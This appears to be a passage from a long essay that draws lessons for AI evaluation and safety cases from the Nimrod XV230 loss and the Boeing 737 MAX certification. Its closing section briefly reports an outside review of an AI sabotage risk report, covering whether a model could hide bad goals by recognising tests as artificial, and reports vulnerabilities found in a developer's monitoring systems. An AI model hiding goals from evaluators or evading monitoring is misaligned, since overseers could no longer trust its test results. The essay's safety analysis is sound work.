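On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. The fire broke out low in the fuselage, in a bay where fuel could run onto a pipe at about 400°C. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

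Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design changes. The manufacturers fitted the original hot-air pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the pipe.

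Most of the wreckage disappeared, so investigators had to rely on photographs and recording equipment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the manufacturer, BAE Systems, as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined". The remaining doubt is mostly about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the pipe was to blame. An earlier military inquiry also blamed the pipe, and a British and an American air-safety agency confirmed that inquiry's main conclusions.

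### How the safety case went wrong

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun. That work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures, which Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, in which it was supposed to list the hazards and then show how to control them. The Ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft's maintenance and support, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

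According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems planned its phases poorly, rushed the work and cut corners. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left unresolved. Many of these had only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

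The project team still had to decide how serious the outstanding hazards were. It labelled H73 "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. He believes a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230.

In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case.

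Much of this was one failure leading to another. BAE Systems left H73 unresolved, its misleading handover hid the gap, and the project team then had no proper analysis to base a rating on. But someone at the project team or QinetiQ could have stopped this by reading the reports. Both organisations neglected this basic check, which suggests that they did so for the same reason.

### The matching subclaims

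The Nimrod's safety case was meant to show that the aircraft's dangerous features were under control, whereas an inability argument is meant to show that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability. The parallels are therefore loose, though some are closer than others.

BAE Systems had listed the fatal hazard, so its error was not simply a failure of imagination. It resembles the error of a red team that lists phishing as a possible attack but never builds a test for it. The safety case also failed to identify the danger from the refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave added in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the case ignored the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and great heat were close together.

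The Nimrod safety case used old design documents as a proxy for the aircraft itself. Human Factors 101 describes the work as "archaeological", because staff did little new analysis and instead collected historical documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. Such documents can show what the designers intended in 1969, but not what happens when later engineers add refuelling equipment near a hot pipe.

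Finding a hidden fault, like eliciting a hidden ability from an AI model, depends on asking the people who know where to look. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks dating from the 1970s, which maintenance crews would have been well placed to explain.

The Nimrod case most closely matches the subclaim about running and grading the tests. A hazard received the reassuring grade "Tolerable" even though the analysis behind it was missing. An evaluator makes the same mistake by counting a crashed practice server as a failed attempt by the model. Haddon-Cave also found many errors of fact, analysis and risk category in BAE Systems' work.

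The evidence is thinnest for the last subclaim, that the tested model represents the released one. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general for describing old aircraft as they were designed and ignoring their age, but his summary does not list this among the faults of the Nimrod's safety case. But the aircraft was changing. The RAF had planned to retire this version in 2006, and in February 2003 the Ministry pushed back its replacement from 2005 to 2009. Until September 2006, the Ministry's audits of ageing aircraft covered their structures but not their systems.

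### "Safe anyway"

The cause Haddon-Cave puts first is a widespread belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He says this fatally undermined the whole process and turned it into paperwork. The belief would explain why the failures were so varied, since someone who already thinks the aircraft is safe has little reason to finish analysing a hazard, read a long report or ask awkward questions at a handover. It had much the same effect as the evaluators' outdated idea, in the earlier example, that a model loses track of its task after an hour.

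Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. If each flight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fire (an invented figure), a fleet would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without one.

The Nimrod's record was even weaker evidence of safety, because the aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment for about 20 of those years. Heavy use in places like Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq came even later. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it gives a new model much better tools and is still reassured by the harmless record of earlier models.

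### The savings goal and the reorganisation

The Review's longest account of shared pressure is its chapter on the Ministry of Defence, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. In 2000 General Sir Sam Cowan, head of the Ministry's new Defence Logistics Organisation, set a goal of cutting its output costs by 20% within about five years. Cowan told the inquiry that the figure was his own and could have been 15% or 25%. He did not assess the overall risks before announcing the goal.

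By mid-2002 the organisation had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had achieved only 5.6% of savings. Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, who took over that September, admitted he had "no idea" whether the target was deliverable. He tried to catch up by cutting costs faster, even though British forces were already in Afghanistan and would soon be in Iraq.

Cowan denied that the goal had done harm. He called it aspirational, said it had not led directly to budget cuts, and expected staff to assess each change for risk separately. Haddon-Cave rejected this, because people lower down treated the goal as an order. A former project team leader said it was "a heinous crime" to exceed a budget.

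The savings and the reorganisation took up the time of the people who were supposed to supervise the safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod project team's leader, George Baber, had so many other duties that he gave it too little attention. One of his senior managers was busy negotiating support contracts, and the safety manager had to handle the safety case largely alone. Haddon-Cave thinks the pressures partly explain these failures but do not excuse them.

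The reorganisation also removed people who might have caught the problem. In 2000 the Ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, whose holder had personally questioned senior officers about whether each type of aircraft was safe to fly. Rigorous audits became rarer. Between 2002 and early 2005, Baber reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could easily challenge his engineering decisions.

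One part of the reorganisation cannot explain the errors in the safety case. The Ministry removed a layer of senior airworthiness oversight above Baber on 1 April 2005, just after the safety case was complete. Baber told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when this happened.

### Weak independence

Baber had two jobs that could conflict. As leader he had to deliver projects on time and within budget, and as project engineer he was responsible for safety and good practice. The Ministry let leaders with engineering qualifications choose whether to do both. Haddon-Cave thought the arrangement unwise but did not blame Baber's superiors, because it was normal at the time and Baber seemed well suited to both jobs.

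The role of the outside check was unclear too. In December 2002, the consultancy Advantage Technical Consulting warned the Ministry that its use of independent safety assurance was inconsistent. Different people thought the outsider was there to advise, assess, assure or audit. Six months later, Baber's team reported that it had appointed QinetiQ as "Independent Safety Assessor". Haddon-Cave calls QinetiQ an independent adviser. He says that QinetiQ never clarified its role and that the team never properly appointed anyone to audit the case. The difference mattered because an auditor has to read the reports even if nobody asks a question, while an adviser can reasonably wait to be asked.

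The shared causes did not reach all three organisations equally.

| Cause | BAE Systems | Project team | QinetiQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% savings goal | No direct effect shown | Yes | No direct effect shown |
| Reorganisation | No direct effect shown | Yes | No direct effect shown |
| Unclear role for the independent adviser | No direct effect shown | Yes | Yes |

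The savings goal applied to the Ministry, not to its contractors. It may have limited what the Ministry would pay them, but that is speculation, and Haddon-Cave, in his summary, blames BAE Systems' rushed work on the company's own planning and management. The best candidate for a single cause of the whole failure is therefore the belief that the aircraft was safe, though separate pressures made matters worse in the project team. That belief does not explain BAE Systems' lack of candour at the handover, because a company can believe an aircraft is safe without misleading its customer.

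Inquiries into disasters also tend to make causes look clearer than they were, because investigators already know the outcome. A fairer test of whether the savings goal weakened safety cases would use the other project teams. One director in the Defence Logistics Organisation was responsible for about 25 aircraft teams, all working under the same goal. If their safety cases got worse after 2000, that would be much better evidence than one crash. Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults common to military safety cases, but without a before-and-after comparison, we can't tell whether they predate the goal.

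### A dispute about dates

Some critics think the faults had been there for years. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, traces the failures to a policy that a senior RAF officer developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. It accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring audits and reports that showed the policy was weakening the airworthiness system throughout the 1990s, and of dating the trouble to 1998 without evidence of his own. It also defends Baber on the grounds that he should have inherited a continuously maintained safety case, but had to commission one because his predecessors had not.

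The page describes this evidence without quoting it, so the charge about the 1988 policy is hard to judge. But parts of the Review support an earlier date. Two of the three design flaws were in place by 1979 and the third by about 1989. Nobody corrected them during the 1990s, which Haddon-Cave calls a "golden period" for airworthiness. An official report of July 1998 described low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, before the cuts he blames could have had much effect. Cowan also said he had inherited large funding gaps from the 1990s.

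An earlier date would weaken the case against the 20% goal more than the case for a common cause, since a policy of neglecting airworthiness would also have affected every part of the work. But if the system was already failing when the RAF had a powerful chief engineer, restoring that post would not be enough to fix it.

### More time and more organisations

A launch date cannot have been the main pressure on a project that lasted four years. Smaller deadlines, such as 31 January 2004 for the end of BAE Systems' second phase, could have led people to rush individual stages. But the spending suggests that nobody devoted much effort to the safety case. It cost a little over £400,000, or about £100,000 a year. Human Factors 101 puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million.

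This is a reason not to judge the quality of an AI evaluation by the length of its testing window. Extra weeks do little to improve the work of a team that expects the model to pass and has other work to do. The Nimrod case is therefore better evidence about shared beliefs and inattention than about release pressure.

Dividing the work among three organisations did not help much either, because each could assume that the others had been careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful organisation misses 20% of serious hazards. If three careful organisations make unrelated errors, all three will miss the same hazard only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). But if each relies on the other two and becomes careless enough to miss 60%, all three will miss the same hazard 22% of the time (0.6^3). The three together would then do slightly worse than one careful organisation, even if nothing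 else linked their errors.

The Ministry's own auditors gave further false reassurance. In a preliminary audit in February 2004, they called the project team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust". In another audit in September 2005, a year before the fire, they praised the team's management of the data in its hazard log, where BAE Systems had recorded the Nimrod's hazards. The auditors were mainly checking whether the team had a good system and followed it, and a well-managed log can still contain a deadly hazard with the wrong label.

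Pennington, who chaired an inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, saw the same thing in a butcher's food-safety plan. The plan contained false statements, claimed that meat cooled at physically impossible speeds and left out bought-in products, which were the source of the outbreak. Environmental health officers inspected the business but missed all of these quite different errors. The faults in this plan and in the Nimrod safety case came to light only because of disasters, so the two examples cannot show how often careless plans do no harm.

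### Who should write a safety case

Haddon-Cave's criticism went beyond QinetiQ's failure. He objected to the routine use of outside consultants who had little practical knowledge of an aircraft, might never have seen one, and produced large amounts of paperwork assuring the customer that it was safe. He also cited Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector testified that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

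Haddon-Cave therefore recommended bringing safety cases in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise case covering its whole life. The regulator would own the case, and either the regulator or the armed services would write and maintain it, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He wanted the regulator to be a new, independent airworthiness authority, so project teams would not be approving their own work.

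AI developers could cite part of Haddon-Cave's recommendations in their own defence, since their staff know a model better than a consultant who sees it for a week, just as the engineers at Kinloss knew the Nimrod's leaks. But BAE Systems built the aircraft, and its detailed knowledge of the design did not make it careful or candid. An AI developer is in the position of both BAE Systems and the RAF, because it both builds and runs the model. The recommendations favour using the developer's knowledge but giving someone else ownership of the safety case.

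The plan has a weakness if the regulator writes the safety case as well as owning it, because the regulator then has a stake in the conclusions and somebody else has to challenge them. The recommendation's wording also allows the services to write the case and the regulator to judge it, which would avoid this problem. In either version, being outside the project matters less than having the knowledge, duty and authority to object. QinetiQ was outside the project, but it did not do the reading it needed to find grounds for an objection.

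### Whether safety cases invite the error

Some engineers blame the safety-case method as well as the people who used it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* counts the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the Nimrod accident, because they had created what Haddon-Cave called a culture of "paper safety". Leveson, who critically examined the approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), has since become its best-known opponent. One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. Reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases, according to *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list. If so, the format could be a common cause of error in every subclaim and in the review.

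The Nimrod accident supports this only in part. The fire risk existed long before anyone wrote a safety case, and without one, people might never have listed H73. The safety case added false reassurance and took up time and money that could have gone into examining the aircraft. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) tries to reduce the bias while keeping the method. Writers look for challenges to each step of the argument before going on to the next, and an independent review comes later. Some challenges are rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false. Others undercut the claim by showing that the evidence offered does not support it.

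Both kinds of counter-evidence were available for hazard H73. The duct that ruptured on XV227 in November 2004 was evidence against calling the hazard tolerable. The argument from 30 years of safe flying was weak because most of those flights took place before the manufacturers fitted the refuelling equipment. Finding either fact would have taken little time. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows how the method works but not how many real faults it would catch. A team that was sure the Nimrod was safe could have filled in a list of challenges as carelessly as it rated the hazards.

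## Whether a company's own reviewers can resist its schedule (the Boeing 737 MAX)

The Nimrod's independent adviser had an unclear role and signed off work it had not read. The reviewers of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a much clearer role, as Boeing employees with formal authority to check the aircraft on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of them asked about weaknesses that later contributed to two crashes, but the MAX entered service with those weaknesses. The case is therefore a good test of whether people inside a company can resist its commercial aims when they also have a duty to someone outside it.

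### The crashes and the software behind them

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were nearly new.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the problem back to 2011, when Boeing faced competition from the more fuel-efficient Airbus A320neo. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits too low to the ground for them to fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. As a result, when the aircraft's nose was already pointing steeply upwards, it could pitch up further and the aircraft could stall, meaning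 its wings would lose lift.

Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

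A crew could survive this fault if someone recognised it. The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA must approve every new airliner, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. At Boeing these people were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them, but they were supposed to decide as the FAA would.

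Each representative used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA introduced a system that let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives. Boeing managers and advisers then acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly because those engineers had been getting too many queries. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

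By the time of the crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Some of the last tasks the FAA delegated to Boeing concerned MCAS. The FAA had planned to retain approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis but delegated it to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 the FAA rejected another relevant analysis that needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The House Transportation Committee blames the extensive delegation on a shortage of FAA staff. The outside check was weakest in the last months before the deadline, when Boeing's representatives most needed support.

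### One aim and four judgements

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to train pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without using a flight simulator. The FAA grades such training from Level A, which can mean just reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option to buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B training, which doesn't require a simulator, "was a design objective".

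The aim most clearly affected how Boeing described MCAS. In May 2013 employees noted in a company database that every new "buzzword" would cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training. Minutes from June record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name inside the company but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

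Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim and that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting. But a review the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the information was fragmented and had gone to disconnected groups, which made the system's implications hard to recognise.

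The same aim probably helps explain why pilots knew so little about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from the original limit of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it either, so poor coordination may explain the timing. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, testified that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without teaching them the details of each system.

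Boeing also relied on pilots to react quickly. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to a fault like this within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The assumption was therefore reasonable for a typical pilot, but it was dangerous if a pilot reacted slowly. The simulator result was still a reason to give pilots more training, which Boeing had a large financial incentive to avoid.

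The link between the training goal and the single sensor is less direct. The committee lists the sensor under faulty assumptions, separately from production pressure. But Boeing did reject another safety feature partly because of the goal. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator that could be compared with the measured airspeed, as on the Boeing 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and the risk that the FAA would require simulator training. They might have objected to a more elaborate MCAS for the same reasons, but that is speculation.

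Boeing had already built a safer version for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | MCAS on the KC-46 tanker | MCAS on the 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements of the stabiliser | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How the pilot stops it | Pull back on the stick | Follow an emergency procedure |

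The comparison with the tanker makes it unlikely that Boeing used the weaker design because it didn't know of a stronger one. It doesn't prove that the training goal was the cause, since the tanker was built for a military customer with different requirements.

These judgements were more dangerous together than separately, because the pilot was the backup for the sensor and Boeing had weakened that backup by leaving MCAS out of the manual. To use invented numbers, suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in a million flights. If crews who know about MCAS lose control in one of every 1,000 such events, there will be one crash in a billion flights. If crews who have never heard of it lose control in one of every ten, there will be one crash in 10 million flights, or 100 times as many. A launch date that rushes both testers and reviewers weakens an inability argument in a similar way.

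### Questions that got the wrong answers

Boeing's reviewers noticed some of these problems. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, a representative asked what would happen if the sensor reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash.

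Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The House Transportation Committee points out that this happened on both flights.

These replies read like the mistakes of people who were confident in their design, and a deadline doesn't obviously explain them. Many people who worked on the Nimrod similarly believed it was "safe anyway". But a colleague's reassurance settled a question that could have gone to the FAA. A regulator with no stake in the design might have asked for a test.

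Representatives also kept quiet because no rule required them to speak. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Their job was to check whether the aircraft complied with the rules, which didn't require Boeing to share that result. An AI evaluator with a similar duty could truthfully report that a model had scored below the danger threshold without mentioning the one run in which it succeeded.

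People higher up knew less. When Teal approved the MCAS redesign, he didn't know that the system used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. He was responsible for major design decisions, but he said he had relied on the engineers' advice. AI executives similarly rely on what their evaluators tell them when they decide on a release.

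The redesign also made some earlier safety work out of date. Boeing had analysed what would happen if one or more parts of the system failed, but it didn't repeat this analysis after making MCAS more powerful. This is the closest match in the Boeing case to the subclaim that the tested model represents the released one.

Boeing did sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule. During an early test flight in March 2016, a pilot accidentally shut down an engine by triggering a badly designed fuel switch. A former employee said that some senior officials were reluctant to fix the switch properly, but they eventually did. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, Boeing suspended all MAX flights because a supplier might have provided defective engine parts. The delay lasted less than a week.

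An engine failure in mid-air is hard to dispute, but the questions about MCAS concerned rare combinations of events, and a confident colleague could explain them away. If this difference holds more widely, schedule pressure in AI evaluations would do the most harm where the evidence is ambiguous, for example when evaluators must decide whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it had poor tools.

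### The 2016 survey of undue pressure

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its own reviewers about the pressure they felt, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. More than 520 people took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. The causes they named included high workload, the schedule, and confusion from acting both as a representative and as one of Boeing's own experts.

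About 520 of Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives took part in the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But if nearly all the participants answered this question, the 39% who reported pressure amount to about 200 people. Even if none of the other representatives had felt any pressure, those 200 would still be about 14% of the total.

Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, added that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. Teal and the MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, knew about the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

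Muilenburg's figure is consistent with the other one, since people can know how to report pressure and still feel it. They may also be afraid to report it, as 29% of respondents in the same survey were concerned about the consequences.

The survey has a more serious limitation as evidence about the crashes, because it measured what representatives felt rather than what they approved. The 39% would include a representative who felt pressure but resisted every demand, and exclude one who had stopped noticing the pressure. The survey also can't show whether pressure led anyone to give the wrong answer about MCAS.

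The people who should have supported the representatives felt pressure too. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, and they did so after the crashes, when confidence was probably low. But a duty to report to a regulator is less useful if the regulator's own engineers expect their managers to side with the company.

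AI developers could easily copy Boeing's survey. If a company asked its evaluators the same questions after every launch and published the answers, outsiders would have better evidence of release pressure than anonymous complaints to reporters. Asking which tests people had cut short would help, because Boeing's survey left the link between pressure and errors unclear.

### Factory problems, compliance and hindsight

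Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX assembly factory in Renton, Washington, warned the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. He later argued for stopping the production line. Boeing kept increasing output, and the first crash came less than five months after his warning.

His account is strong evidence that Boeing's managers put production first, but it offers little evidence about MCAS. He had no part in designing the aircraft, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the problems he identified contributed to either crash. Competition with Airbus can put pressure on both the factory and certification without both pressures leading to the same accident.

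Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the rules. A draft FAA review from early 2019 also found that Boeing had met the requirements for what it had to tell the agency about MCAS. The committee replies that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in less than five months, the rules must be flawed. This is a fair criticism, but it also means that representatives could follow the rules and still let a dangerous design through, so more courage would not have been enough without a wider duty to report.

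The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, and its language is often harsher than its evidence requires. The committee's announcement of the report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), states that investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of documents. As with the Nimrod inquiry, hindsight may make the warnings in those documents look clearer than they were. To judge how much the warnings mean, we would need to know how often engineers raise similar worries about aircraft that never crash.

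This objection applies less to the documents about pilot training. Boeing employees wrote down in 2013 why they wanted to play down MCAS, so nobody had to infer their motive after the crashes.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, sets out the act's main requirements, several of which address particular failures in the MAX's certification.

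| Problem with the MAX | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose its own representatives | The FAA approves each one |
| Managers stood between representatives and the FAA | FAA safety advisers communicate directly with representatives |
| Nobody outside Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots | The FAA checks such assumptions before delegating work on safety-critical features |
| The FAA had too few engineers | The FAA reviews its staffing |
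| Employees feared the consequences of speaking up | Legal protection for whistleblowers covers manufacturers' staff, contractors and suppliers |

The law kept delegation but gave representatives a more direct route to the regulator. This seems sensible, since Boeing's staff knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, and several had asked useful questions but needed a way to get answers from someone other than a colleague.

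The FAA was slow to carry out the law. By December 2021 it had missed the deadline for its staffing review, and its Seattle office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 representatives, almost the same ratio as before the crashes. The office was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing, and an independent panel that the law had created was reviewing the company's safety culture and its ability to do delegated work.

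The problem also occurred outside Boeing. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". Kucera was one of seven whistleblowers in the report, so his account doesn't show how common the practice was. But an AI evaluation team has a similar conflict if its manager expects it both to test a model and to get it ready for launch.

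### AI evaluators have less protection

AI evaluators usually have no legal duty to a regulator. None of the employees who complained about the tests of GPT-4o or o3 was acting on a regulator's behalf, and their main options were to persuade a manager, resign or talk to a reporter. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to a regulator and a reporting process that almost all of them understood, yet many still felt undue pressure. AI evaluators have less protection and much shorter schedules, so at least some of them probably feel it too.

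The pressure on them isn't necessarily worse, though. Some AI developers have internal stress-testing teams, while Boeing's representatives mainly checked compliance. Evaluators can also rerun a model test in hours, so settling a disagreement may take far less work than redesigning an aircraft. A developer that can release a high-risk model with extra safeguards also has less to lose from an unwelcome result than Boeing had under its contract with Southwest.

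Like the Nimrod's safety case, the MAX's certification went wrong despite a long schedule. Boeing had more than five years between choosing to update the 737 and getting the FAA's approval. The pressure came from a commercial requirement that Boeing set near the start and that still influenced decisions years later. An AI developer could create similar pressure by promising customers a product that depends on a model staying below a danger threshold. Its evaluators might then face pressure to find the model safe even if they had plenty of time.

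A wider duty to report would help with this more than a longer testing window. Boeing's representatives could have told the FAA about the ten-second test in a single email, years before the first crash. An equivalent duty for AI evaluators would cover any result that casts serious doubt on the safety argument, even if the model's final score is below the threshold. But somebody outside the company would have to receive the report, understand it and have the power to delay the release.

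## Whether outside evaluators remove the shared cause

Boeing's representatives had a duty to the regulator but worked for Boeing. The staff of an outside evaluator, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, don't work for the developer, so they don't answer to the manager who wants the launch and lose little if it is delayed. They write their own tasks and scaffolds, so they may think of an attack that the developer's red team missed. They can also disagree with the developer in public without risking their jobs. If outsiders do differ in all these ways, their mistakes should have little in common with the developer's, and they should catch most of the errors that the developer's staff let through.

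### What outsiders add

METR's work on Anthropic is good evidence for this view. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users' work, but called several of the report's subclaims weak. For instance, METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial.

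METR also objected that the sabotage report gave only the final count from Anthropic's staff survey, 0 out of 16. It suspected that the follow-up questions had pressured the five people who changed their answers. It doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch a new ability, and recommended tests that could put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR took the original answers from Anthropic's own system card, so an employee could have raised the same objection, but if anyone did, it didn't change the report's wording.

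Other criticisms did change the report. METR first reviewed a draft from 11 February, and Anthropic revised it in response. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it, whereas METR thought such goals could also arise at other stages of training. This omission by Anthropic's staff was much like overlooking a route to harm, and an outsider noticed it within two weeks.

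Outsiders can also reject an argument altogether. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, METR thought, was that an internal survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Even one outside evaluator can find new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Updates* page, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found vulnerabilities at OpenAI in three weeks.

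A second organisation may also use different methods. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests of the model's skill at software and AI development, so a fault in one institute's scaffold would not necessarily have affected the other's scores.

These cases show that outsiders find faults that insiders missed or left alone, but not what share of the faults they find. Measuring that share would require something like the planted errors described earlier.

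### Two reviewers with one deadline

The earlier example, in which one evaluation in four is rushed, can also show how much a second reviewer helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an internal reviewer and an outside reviewer each miss a given error 2% of the time when unrushed and 20% of the time when rushed.

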